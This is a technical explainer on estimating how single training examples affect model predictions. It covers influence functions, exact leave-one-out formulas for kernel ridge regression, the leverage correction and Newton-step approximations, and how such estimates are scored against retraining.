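# Estimating the influence of single training examples with kernel methods, and how well the estimates match retraining

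## What it means for one training example to affect a prediction

Training data attribution traces a machine learning model's outputs back to the examples in its training set. A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training chooses parameter values that keep the average loss, a measure of error, small across the training examples. Every example contributes to the final values, and the obvious way to measure one example's contribution is to leave it out, retrain and compare the two models. Statisticians were studying such deletions in linear regression by the 1970s, largely to find outliers. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied the statisticians' tools to modern classifiers to find mislabelled emails in a spam dataset and to explain why a hospital-readmission model failed on children.

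Retraining is slow, so most methods estimate its result from a model that has already been trained. Many of them treat the model as a kernel machine, which makes a prediction by comparing the new input with each training input. For some kernel machines, the exact effect of removing a training example can be calculated from a single fit. Large neural networks have no such formula, and the only way to find out how accurate an estimate is is to retrain the model.

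### The leave-one-out effect

Koh and Liang illustrated their method on the task of telling handwritten 7s from handwritten 1s. Each image is a list $x$ of pixel values, with label $y = +1$ for a 7 and $y = -1$ for a 1. A logistic regression model multiplies each pixel value by a parameter and adds the products to get a score $\theta^\top x$, called the logit. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the logit into a probability that the image shows a 7. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L(z_i, \theta) = \log(1 + \exp(-y_i\,\theta^\top x_i))$ over the $n$ training examples $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$.

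Now delete example $i$, train again on the remaining $n-1$, and call the new parameters $\hat\theta_{-i}$. For a test example $z$ and a model output $f$, the leave-one-out effect is

$$\Delta_i(z) = f(z, \hat\theta_{-i}) - f(z, \hat\theta),$$

the output after removal minus the output before. If the logit of a test 7 falls from 2.0 to 1.9 when a certain training image goes, then $\Delta_i = -0.1$, and that image had been pushing the test image towards "7". An influence estimate, written $\hat\Delta_i$ below, is any number computed without this retraining and meant to predict $\Delta_i$.

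A single training example can greatly change a model's predictions, although in large datasets most examples have a tiny effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, give a case from ordinary least-squares regression. The training points lie along the line $y = 2x$, except for one at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$, where the line would give 10. That point tilts the fitted line so far that it predicts every training value badly.

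Measuring the effect of each of the $n$ examples takes $n$ retrainings, each leaving out a different example, in addition to the original fit. Koh and Liang trained a ten-digit version of the classifier on 55,000 images. At a minute per fit, retraining without each image in turn would take about 38 days on one machine, though the fits are independent and can run in parallel. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that if all $n+1$ models are stored, they can be evaluated on further test examples without more training. For the ten-digit classifier, which has 7,840 parameters, that means storing about 430 million numbers.

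The effect depends on which output $f$ one measures. The usual choices in classification are the logit of the correct class (or its margin over the other classes) and the loss on the test example. Removing a helpful example lowers the correct-class logit and raises the loss. The two outputs also differ in scale. In the example above, the drop in the logit from 2.0 to 1.9 raises the loss by about 0.012. The same drop from 6.0 to 5.9, on an image already classified with high confidence, raises it by about 0.00026, some 48 times less. The two outputs therefore give nearly the same ranking of training examples for one test image, apart from its direction, but different comparisons between test images. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the raw logit for binary logistic regression, while Koh and Liang report changes in loss.

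### Two versions of the effect

Logistic regression with a strictly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) has one best set of parameters, and training always ends there. A neural network's loss has many low points. Where training stops depends on the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes both. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds will give somewhat different outputs. Because of this variation, called seed noise, the leave-one-out effect can be defined in two ways.

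The first version holds the seed $s$ fixed and compares two runs that differ only in the missing example:

$$\Delta_i(z; s) = f(z, \theta^{s}_{-i}) - f(z, \theta^{s}).$$

The second version is the change in the average output over seeds, $\mathbb{E}_s[f(z,\theta^s_{-i})] - \mathbb{E}_s[f(z,\theta^s)]$. This equals the average of the fixed-seed effects over seeds, but any one fixed-seed effect may be far from that average.

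They answer different questions. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a method for the fixed-seed version, separate what an example did to one specific model from what the training procedure would do, on average, without it. Their argument rests on a decomposition. If $\hat f$ is a prediction of the retrained output $f$, its expected squared error over seeds is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

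A better method can shrink the first term. The second term is seed noise, which no function of the dataset can predict. Fixing the seed removes this noise and makes perfect prediction possible in principle.

Networks train on small batches of examples, so even with the seed fixed, deleting one example can change every later batch if the examples after it shift forward to fill the gap. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on large-scale attribution, avoids this by deleting the example from its own batch, which shrinks from 8 examples to 7, and leaving the other batches unchanged.

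Estimating the average version takes more training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one effect to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ trained models, so estimating all $n$ effects takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$. The average can also make a training point look unimportant when removing it changes how much predictions vary across seeds. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a one-dimensional regression task. Removing one training point shifted the mean prediction most, while removing another shifted the mean only modestly but sharply widened the spread across seeds.

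### Gradients, the Hessian and the influence function

The standard shortcut uses two objects from calculus. One is the gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. In the 1s-and-7s classifier, the gradient for a training example is $-(1-p_i)\,y_i x_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model is already nearly certain of an image's correct label, the gradient is near zero and the image has little effect on the parameters.

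The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. At the minimum $\hat\theta$, the gradients of all the training examples cancel. Removing one example upsets this balance, and the parameters move until the remaining gradients cancel again. For the same leftover gradient, they move farther in directions where the loss curves less. The inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ converts the leftover gradient into a movement of the parameters.

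To turn this into a formula, let the weight of one example vary smoothly instead of deleting the example outright. Write $R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_j L(z_j,\theta)$ for the average training loss and let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_i,\theta)$. With $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original fit. With $\epsilon = -1/n$ the term for example $i$ vanishes, which is removal. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

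$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon = 0$:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Multiply by $-1/n$ for removal, and by the gradient of the output $f$ to pass from parameters to predictions. The result is the influence function:

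$$\hat\Delta_i(z) = \frac1n\,\nabla f(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the one trained model. Multiplying $H^{-1}$ by the test example's gradient takes the most computation, but we need to do it only once per test example. Each training example then requires one gradient and one inner product (multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results).

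Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang define it as the effect of adding weight to an example, so their value must be multiplied by $-1/n$ to give the effect of removing the example. Park and colleagues subtract the output after removal from the output before it, as do Mlodozeniec and colleagues. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) defines influence as Koh and Liang do, but mistakenly omits the minus sign when giving the removal effect.

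The formula is a straight-line approximation that uses the slope at $\epsilon = 0$ to estimate the effect of moving to $\epsilon = -1/n$. For example, if we fit a single number to $n$ measurements by squared loss, the best fit is their mean $\bar y$. Removing $y_i$ changes the mean by $(\bar y - y_i)/(n-1)$, while the influence function gives $(\bar y - y_i)/n$. The estimate has the right sign but is 10% too small when $n = 10$, and the gap is negligible when $n$ is 55,000. The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, which still includes the removed example.

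Koh and Liang also checked whether the formula needs all its parts. In the 1s-and-7s classifier, the estimated effect on the test logit is $-\frac1n(1-p_i)\,y_i\,x^\top H^{-1}x_i$. Dropping the factor $1-p_i$ overstated the influence of many training images. Dropping $H^{-1}$ was worse, because it leaves the plain inner product $x^\top x_i$, which can't be negative because pixel values never are. Every training 7 then appears to help a test 7, but many of the harmful training images had the same label as the test image.

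The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss. A neural network's loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions, and then the inverse of the Hessian $H$ may not exist or may have no sensible meaning. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix with no directions of negative curvature, and add a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal (damping) so that the inverse exists. The result is still an influence estimate, but the derivation now guarantees little about it.

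### Kernels and feature maps

A feature map $\phi$ turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and a kernel scores the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their features:

$$K(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top\phi(x').$$

For a single number $x$, the features $(x^2, \sqrt2\,x, 1)$ give $K(x,x') = (xx'+1)^2$. The right-hand side can be computed without listing the features, so a short kernel formula can stand for a very long or even infinite list. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets a width, has infinitely many features. It is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. A theorem in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) shows that a similarity function is an inner product under some feature map exactly when it is positive definite, meaning that a table of similarities between any set of inputs never yields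 a negative squared length.

A linear model fitted on the features, with the usual penalty on large parameters, can be rewritten so that the features disappear:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,K(x_i,x).$$

*Large-scale Kernel Methods and Applications to Lifelong Robot Learning* (2019) derives this form from the representer theorem. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is the representer weight of training example $i$. Removing example $i$ changes the other weights too, so the effect on the prediction is generally not just the loss of the term $\alpha_i K(x_i,x)$.

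The kernel still determines which training examples can affect which predictions. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine (another kernel classifier) with a Gaussian kernel to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, and training images far from the test image in pixel distance had almost no influence on the prediction. A neural network can also provide a feature map for a kernel, because the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters is a list of numbers computed from the input.

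### Scoring estimates against retraining

Given true effects $\Delta_i$ for some set of examples and estimates $\hat\Delta_i$ for the same ones, the usual score is a correlation. Pearson correlation compares sizes:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)(\hat\Delta_i-\bar{\hat\Delta})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\Delta_i-\bar\Delta)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat\Delta_i-\bar{\hat\Delta})^2}},$$

where bars denote means. It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation, $\rho$, is the same formula applied to ranks, and reaches 1 whenever the order is right. For true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 10 and estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 4, Spearman is 1 and Pearson about 0.89. Basu and colleagues report both but argue that Spearman is often the better choice, since most users want the influential examples in the right order. Neither one checks absolute size: estimates that are all ten times too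 small score as well as correct ones.

How well the estimates match retraining also depends on which training examples are tested. Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest estimates for a test image and retrained without each one, one at a time. The effects of such images vary widely, so they are easier to rank correctly than typical examples. *LoRIF* instead picks 50 training examples at random before computing any estimates.

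Scoring single removals is expensive, and in deep networks the effects can drown in seed noise. Park and colleagues therefore proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which removes many examples at once. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, each holding a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, and train a model on each. For a test example $z$, the score is the rank correlation between the outputs of these models and the sums of the estimates for the examples left out:

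$$\mathrm{LDS}(z) = \rho\Big(\big\{f(z,\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\notin S_j}\hat\Delta_i(z)\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

Park and colleagues sum the scores of the examples kept, with the opposite sign. The two sums differ by a constant, so the ranking and the LDS are the same. The final LDS is the average over test examples.

Every retrained model now gives information about all $n$ examples. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 models were enough for a stable value. Averaging the outputs over several seeds for each subset reduces the noise further. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with 100 subsets, each containing half the training set.

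Adding up single-example estimates to predict the effect of removing a set relies on an assumption, described in the guide to *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, that removing the set has roughly the summed effect of removing its members one by one. Influence functions add up in this way by construction because they are linear approximations, but true effects may not. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. Also, an LDS at $\alpha = 0.5$ on 50,000 images comes from models that each lack 25,000 of them, which is very different from removing one. Ilyas and Engstrom stay closer to the full dataset by dropping a random 1% at a time, so an LDS from their experiments and one from Wang and colleagues measure different things even on the same network.

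## Kernel ridge and logistic regression, where one fit is enough

Kernel ridge regression fits a kernel machine by squared error, with a penalty on large parameters. A single fit gives the leave-one-out effect of every training example exactly. Write the prediction as $f(x)=\theta^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ is the feature map. Training minimises

$$F(\theta)=\frac12\sum_{j=1}^n\big(y_j-\theta^\top\phi(x_j)\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

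where $\lambda>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. This objective sums the losses instead of averaging them, so removing an example leaves the penalty as it was.

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives $\lambda\theta=\sum_j r_j\,\phi(x_j)$, where $r_j=y_j-f(x_j)$ is the residual, the part of the label that the model fails to fit. The representer weight of example $j$ is therefore $\alpha_j=r_j/\lambda$. Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and let $k(x)$ list the kernel values between $x$ and each training input. The predictions on the training set are $K\alpha$, and each label is a prediction plus a residual, so $y=K\alpha+\lambda\alpha$. Solving for $\alpha$ gives

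$$\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad f(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

Let $a_i(x)$ be the $i$-th entry of $k(x)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Then $f(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,y_i$, a weighted sum of the labels in which the weights depend only on the inputs. If we raise $y_i$ by 1 and refit, $f(x)$ changes by $a_i(x)$. At the example's own input, this weight is its leverage, $h_{ii}=a_i(x_i)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The fitted value at $x_i$ depends mostly on the other examples when the leverage is near 0, and stays close to $y_i$ when it is near 1.

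### The exact effect of a removal

The derivation replaces the removal by a change of label. Let $f_{-i}$ be the model trained without example $i$. Put the example back, but with the label $f_{-i}(x_i)$, which is what that model already predicts for it. The model $f_{-i}$ fits the new label with no error, and it was already the best fit to everything else, so training on all $n$ examples returns $f_{-i}$ again. Removing example $i$ therefore has the same effect as changing its label from $y_i$ to $f_{-i}(x_i)$:

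$$f_{-i}(x)-f(x)=a_i(x)\,\big(f_{-i}(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

The right-hand side still contains an unknown, the error $e_i=y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)$ that the model makes on example $i$ when it has never seen it. To find it, set $x=x_i$. The left-hand side is then $r_i-e_i$ and the right-hand side is $-h_{ii}e_i$, so $e_i=r_i/(1-h_{ii})$. Substituting this back gives the leave-one-out effect:

$$\Delta_i(x)=-\frac{a_i(x)\,r_i}{1-h_{ii}}.$$

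Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, state the formula for $e_i$ and trace it to a 1974 paper by Stone. They average the squared errors $e_i^2$ over the training set to estimate how well a model will do on new data. With several classes, each class has its own residual, but all classes share the divisor $1-h_{ii}$.

With $G=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, we have $r_i=\lambda\alpha_i$ and $1-h_{ii}=\lambda G_{ii}$. The factor $\lambda$ cancels in their ratio, giving $e_i=\alpha_i/G_{ii}$, though $G$ still depends on $\lambda$. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues, 2022) uses this form to find the change in the model's weights. In the sign convention used here, removing example $i$ changes the representer weight of example $j$ by $-G_{ji}\alpha_i/G_{ii}$. For $j=i$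 the change is $-\alpha_i$, so the weight becomes zero. The other weights generally change too, which compensates for the missing example.

Pawelczyk and colleagues studied how deleting one person's data on request affects advice given to others, such as "raise your income by this much and the loan will be approved." They report that deleting as few as two training examples could invalidate up to 95% of such recommendations.

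The single fit may require a lot of computation, because inverting $K+\lambda I$ takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. For the 55,000 images in Koh and Liang's ten-digit task, the matrix would have about 3 billion entries.

### What the influence function leaves out

For the same model, the influence function from the previous section needs two gradients and a Hessian. The gradient of the prediction is $\phi(x)$, and the gradient of the loss on example $i$ is $-r_i\,\phi(x_i)$. Stack the training features as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. The Hessian of $F$ is then $\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I$, and the influence function is

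$$\hat\Delta_i(x)=-r_i\;\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x_i).$$

The factor $1/n$ in the earlier formula has gone because the Hessian here is that of a sum.

This gradient form uses a matrix with one row per parameter, while the kernel form uses a matrix with one row per training example. They give the same number. To see why, multiply out both sides of

$$(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)\,\Phi^\top=\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top+\lambda I).$$

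Each side equals $\Phi^\top\Phi\Phi^\top+\lambda\Phi^\top$. Multiplying by the inverse of the first bracket on the left and the inverse of the second on the right gives

$$(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top=\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Since $\Phi\Phi^\top=K$ and $\phi(x)^\top\Phi^\top=k(x)^\top$, multiplying on the left by $\phi(x)^\top$ and taking the $i$-th entry turns the gradient form into $a_i(x)$. So

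$$\hat\Delta_i(x)=-a_i(x)\,r_i.$$

This is the exact formula without the division by $1-h_{ii}$.

For squared loss, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the Hessian of the loss when the model is linear in its parameters. The same algebra holds when row $j$ of $\Phi$ is the gradient of a neural network's output at $x_j$. An influence function with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore a kernel formula, with inner products of gradients as the kernel, and it omits the leverage in networks too. The exact removal formula does not extend to neural networks in general, because its derivation assumes a model fitted by kernel ridge regression.

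The factor is missing because the estimate's Hessian still includes example $i$'s curvature, $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$, after example $i$ is removed. For the mean of $n$ measurements in the previous section, every leverage is $1/n$, which explains the shortfall found there.

### A two-point example

Take two training examples with labels $y=(1,0)$ and a test input $x$, with

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k(x)=(0.8,\;0.6),\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

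The inverse of $K+\lambda I$ has 0.75 on the diagonal and $-0.25$ off it. The representer weights are therefore $(0.75,-0.25)$, and the prediction is $0.8\times0.75-0.6\times0.25=0.45$.

For example 1, $a_1(x)=0.45$, the residual is $r_1=0.5\times0.75=0.375$ and the leverage is $h_{11}=1-0.5\times0.75=0.625$. The exact effect is $-0.45\times0.375/0.375=-0.45$. Retraining confirms this, because a model trained only on example 2, whose label is 0, predicts 0 everywhere, so the prediction at $x$ falls from 0.45 to 0. The influence function gives $-0.45\times0.375=-0.169$, a little over a third of the true effect.

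With a weaker penalty the estimate nearly vanishes:

| | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before removal | 0.450 | 0.660 |
| Residual $r_1$ | 0.375 | 0.0131 |
| Leverage $h_{11}$ | 0.625 | 0.987 |
| Exact effect of removing example 1 | −0.450 | −0.660 |
| Influence function | −0.169 | −0.0087 |

At $\lambda=0.01$ the model fits example 1 almost perfectly, so the residual is tiny. The influence function is proportional to the residual and captures about 1.3% of the effect of removing the example. The residual is small because training on the example pulled the model's prediction close to its label, and only the leverage shows this.

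Removing example 2 instead raises the prediction by 0.083 at $\lambda=0.5$, and the influence function gives 0.031. The ratio is again 0.375, since both examples have the same leverage. When all leverages are equal, the influence function is a constant multiple of the true effect, so correlation scores can't detect its error. When leverages differ, the influence function can rank examples incorrectly. Suppose one example has $a_i(x)r_i=0.1$ and leverage 0.9, and another has $a_i(x)r_i=0.2$ and leverage 0.2. The influence function ranks the second example as more influential, but the true effects are $-1$ and $-0.25$.

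Leverage depends on how unusual an input is and how flexible the model is. With a Gaussian kernel, an input far from all the others has kernel values near 0 with them and 1 with itself, so its leverage is about $1/(1+\lambda)$, or 0.99 at $\lambda=0.01$. Removing that example changes predictions a great deal near the input and hardly at all elsewhere. With $d$ features, the leverages of all $n$ examples add up to less than $d$, so the average is below $d/n$. Only a few examples can therefore have high leverage in a model with 10 features and 55,000 examples, while all of them can if there are as many features as examples.

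### Logistic loss and the Newton step

The label-swapping argument fails in logistic regression because the prediction is not a weighted sum of the labels. The usual substitute starts from the full-data fit and takes one step of Newton's method towards the fit without example $i$. Newton's method approximates a function by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to the quadratic's minimum.

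As in the 1s-and-7s classifier, labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the gradient of the loss on example $i$ is $-(1-p_i)\,y_i\,\phi(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct label. The example's contribution to the Hessian is $\beta_i\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$, where $\beta_i=p_i(1-p_i)$. The Hessian of the full penalised objective is $H=\sum_j\beta_j\,\phi(x_j)\phi(x_j)^\top+\lambda I$. Deleting example $i$ leaves a gradient of $+(1-p_i)\,y_i\,\phi(x_i)$ from the other terms and a Hessian of $H_{-i}=H-\beta_i\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$. The Newton step is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient:

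$$\hat\theta^{\,\mathrm{NS}}_{-i}-\hat\theta=-(1-p_i)\,y_i\;H_{-i}^{-1}\phi(x_i).$$

This seems to require a new matrix inverse for every example. It doesn't, because multiplying $H_{-i}$ by $H^{-1}\phi(x_i)$ gives $(1-h_i)\,\phi(x_i)$, where

$$h_i=\beta_i\;\phi(x_i)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x_i)$$

is the leverage for logistic regression. Hence $H_{-i}^{-1}\phi(x_i)=H^{-1}\phi(x_i)/(1-h_i)$, a case of the Sherman-Morrison formula for updating an inverse. The Newton-step estimate of the change in the logit is

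$$\hat\Delta_i^{\mathrm{NS}}(x)=-\frac{(1-p_i)\,y_i\;\phi(x)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x_i)}{1-h_i}.$$

Without the denominator, this is the influence function. With squared loss instead of logistic loss, $\beta_i$ becomes 1 and $(1-p_i)\,y_i$ becomes $r_i$, which recovers the exact formula for kernel ridge regression. The estimate can also be written in terms of the kernel, because $\phi(x)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x_i)$ is the $i$-th entry of $k(x)^\top(BK+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $B$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\beta_j$.

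Daryl Pregibon introduced this approximation for logistic regression in 1981. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) say in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that he had already noticed how accurate it was. Kamiar Rahnama Rad and Arian Maleki used it in 2020 to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on each example after training it on the rest. In that literature it is called approximate leave-one-out, or ALO. TRAK reduces a network to a logistic regression, then starts from the same approximation.

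The estimate is exact for squared loss because the objective is quadratic, so one Newton step reaches its minimum. The curvature of logistic loss, $p_j(1-p_j)$, changes with the parameters, but the step uses its value at the old fit. To see how much this can matter, suppose ten examples share a single logit $\theta$, with no penalty and $m$ positive labels. The fitted value is $\log\big(m/(10-m)\big)$, and removing one positive example changes it by $\log\big((m-1)/m\big)$. The influence function gives $-1/m$. Every leverage is 0.1, so the Newton step gives $-1/(0.9m)$.

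| Positive labels among ten | Retraining | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.223 | −0.200 | −0.222 |
| 2 | −0.693 | −0.500 | −0.556 |
| 1 | no finite value | −1.000 | −1.111 |

Removing one of five positive examples barely changes the curvature per example, from 0.250 to 0.247, and the Newton step is off by less than half a percent. Removing one of two lowers the curvature from 0.160 to 0.099. The Newton step uses the old curvature, so it stops short of the true minimum and misses a fifth of the effect. When the only positive example is removed, the loss on the rest keeps falling as $\theta$ decreases, so retraining has no finite solution, but both estimates still give ordinary-looking numbers.

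The correction also adds computation. Computing the influence function takes one product with $H^{-1}$ per test example, whereas computing the leverages takes one per training example, though the leverages can be reused for every test example.

### Koh and Liang's MNIST test

The early evidence that such estimates work in practice came from the uncorrected influence function. Koh and Liang fitted logistic regression to all ten classes of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an $L_2$ penalty of 0.01. For a test image the model misclassified, they plotted the actual change in test loss against the estimated change for the 500 training images with the largest estimates. The points lay close to the diagonal. They reported no correlation coefficient for this model.

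With 7,840 parameters, the Hessian has about 61 million entries, so Koh and Liang avoided inverting it. They found the product $H^{-1}v$ by minimising $\frac12t^\top Ht-v^\top t$ over $t$, which needs only products of $H$ with a vector. They also tried a random method that needs less computation. It starts from $v$ and repeatedly replaces the current estimate $u$ with $v+(I-H_s)u$, where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training image. The average of ten 5,000-step runs was accurate, even though the runs together used fewer draws than there were training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

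This was a favourable case for a method that ignores leverage. Summed over the ten classes, the average leverage is below $7{,}840/55{,}000$, or about 0.14, and the penalty lowers it further. The average is only a rough guide to the images in the test, which Koh and Liang selected for their large estimates. Even so, one would expect the points to lie on the diagonal when few leverages are large.

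In the same paper, the influence function failed on a support vector machine trained to tell 1s from 7s with the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-s)$, where $s$ is the score for the correct label. The hinge loss is made of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The influence function therefore doesn't account for how close an example is to the bend, and it considerably overestimated the effects of removal. The leverage correction would not have helped, because an example whose loss has no curvature has zero leverage. Koh and Liang instead kept the trained model and replaced the hinge with a smooth curve when computing the estimates. For the 100 most influential training images, the Pearson correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.95 with a curve very close to the hinge and 0.91 with a much rounder one.

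### Adding the leverage back

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on models with far more features per example. They fitted logistic regressions with mild penalties to fixed features, mostly from pretrained networks, on five two-class tasks with images, emails and sounds. The dog-versus-fish task had 1,800 training images and 2,048 features, and spam detection had 4,137 emails and 3,294 features. Their rescaled influence function divides each example's influence function by $1-h_i$ and, for a set of examples, sums the results. For a single example, it is the Newton-step estimate.

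They removed sets of 0.1% to 5% of the training data, some random, some clustered and some chosen for their large estimated influence, and retrained without each set. They then compared estimated and actual changes in test predictions, test loss and training loss. The influence function typically underestimated the changes. The rescaled version's estimates were close to the actual changes in almost every case and agreed with a Newton step for the whole set, with visible errors on the sound dataset and on the smallest subsamples of a film-review dataset. A stronger penalty brought the two methods' estimates closer together, as the formula implies, because it lowers every leverage.

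In one experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins gave a test image of a vehicle the wrong label (calling a car a truck, for instance), added it to the training set, and estimated how removing it alone would change the model's logit for that same image. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the retrained values than the influence function's estimates were. The influence function can easily underestimate the effect of such an image when the model has enough features to fit the false label, because the image then has a small residual and large leverage, as in the two-point example at $\lambda=0.01$. Someone looking for planted examples with the influence function alone could therefore miss the ones the model fits most closely.

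The results also help explain a 2019 finding by Koh and colleagues. They found that influence functions for groups of examples gave estimates that correlated well with retraining but were too small, and they could not say why both were true. If most examples have similar leverages, the estimates are roughly a fixed fraction of the true effects, which produces both patterns. When the task was to tell cats from dogs, the leverages evidently differed enough that the influence function ranked the removed sets in the wrong order, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

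The paper's theorem bounds the distance between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step for a set of $k$ examples. It assumes that:

- each example's loss is convex;
- no example has too large a gradient, and all leverages stay below some limit less than 1;
- different examples overlap little, in the sense that the product of one example's features with another's, through $H^{-1}$, is small;
- the gradient of the measured output also has a small product with each example's features.

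Under these assumptions, the distance between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step grows at most as $k^2$. This bound does not cover the distance between the Newton step and the result of retraining. For one example, the rescaled estimate equals the Newton step by definition, so only the distance to retraining remains to be bounded.

### How far the Newton step is from retraining

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) addresses this question. Earlier guarantees required the loss to curve upwards by at least a fixed amount at every parameter value. Logistic loss flattens out as the parameters grow, so it fails this condition without a penalty. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ supplies the missing curvature, but the resulting bound grows as $1/\lambda^3$. Penalties used in practice are small, so the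 bound is too large to be useful.

Their theorem needs curvature only near the end of the Newton step. Let $g$ and $H_{-i}$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss without example $i$, both at the full-data fit, and let $H_\theta$ be the Hessian of the same reduced loss at parameters $\theta$. In its simplest form the theorem has three conditions:

- within a distance $\rho$ of the end of the step, the curvature is at least $1/C$ in every direction;
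- along the step, $\|(H_\theta-H_{-i})\,H_{-i}^{-1}g\|\le c$, so the Hessian changes little in the direction of travel;
- $cC<\rho$.

The reduced loss then has a minimum within $cC$ of the Newton-step estimate. If the loss is convex, this minimum is the retrained model.

The proof uses the fact that the Newton step would cancel the gradient completely if the Hessian were constant. Any gradient left after the step therefore comes from the change in the Hessian along the way, and its size is at most $c$. Moving a distance $t$ from the end point, through a region with curvature of at least $1/C$, increases the slope in that direction by at least $t/C$. The loss must be rising beyond $t=cC$, so the minimum lies within that distance of the end point. In the one-parameter example with a single positive label, the reduced loss has no minimum, and no choice of $\rho$ meets the conditions.

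To compare the two estimates, Rubinstein and Hopkins work out the error rates for logistic regression without a penalty. The $d$ features are independent standard Gaussians, the best parameters have a length that does not grow with $d$ or $n$, and $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For the removal of one example, and up to logarithmic factors, the distances between parameter vectors scale as

$$\big\|\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta_{-i}^{\,\mathrm{NS}}\big\|\sim\frac{d}{n^2},\qquad \big\|\hat\theta_{-i}^{\,\mathrm{NS}}-\hat\theta_{-i}^{\,\mathrm{IF}}\big\|\sim\frac{d^{3/2}}{n^2},$$

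where IF marks the influence function. For large $d$ the influence function's error is therefore about $\sqrt d$ times that of the Newton step.

These errors are easier to judge relative to the size of the effect. In this setting, $H$ is roughly $n$ times a constant and a feature vector has length about $\sqrt d$, so removing one example moves the parameters by about $\sqrt d/n$. The relative error is then on the order of $d/n$ for the influence function, the same order as the average leverage, and $\sqrt d/n$ for the Newton step. With 100 features and a million examples, these are about one part in 10,000 and one part in 100,000. The theorem therefore establishes the Newton step's advantage where both estimates are already excellent for a single example. The difference matters in practice when $d$ is close to $n$, which the assumption excludes.

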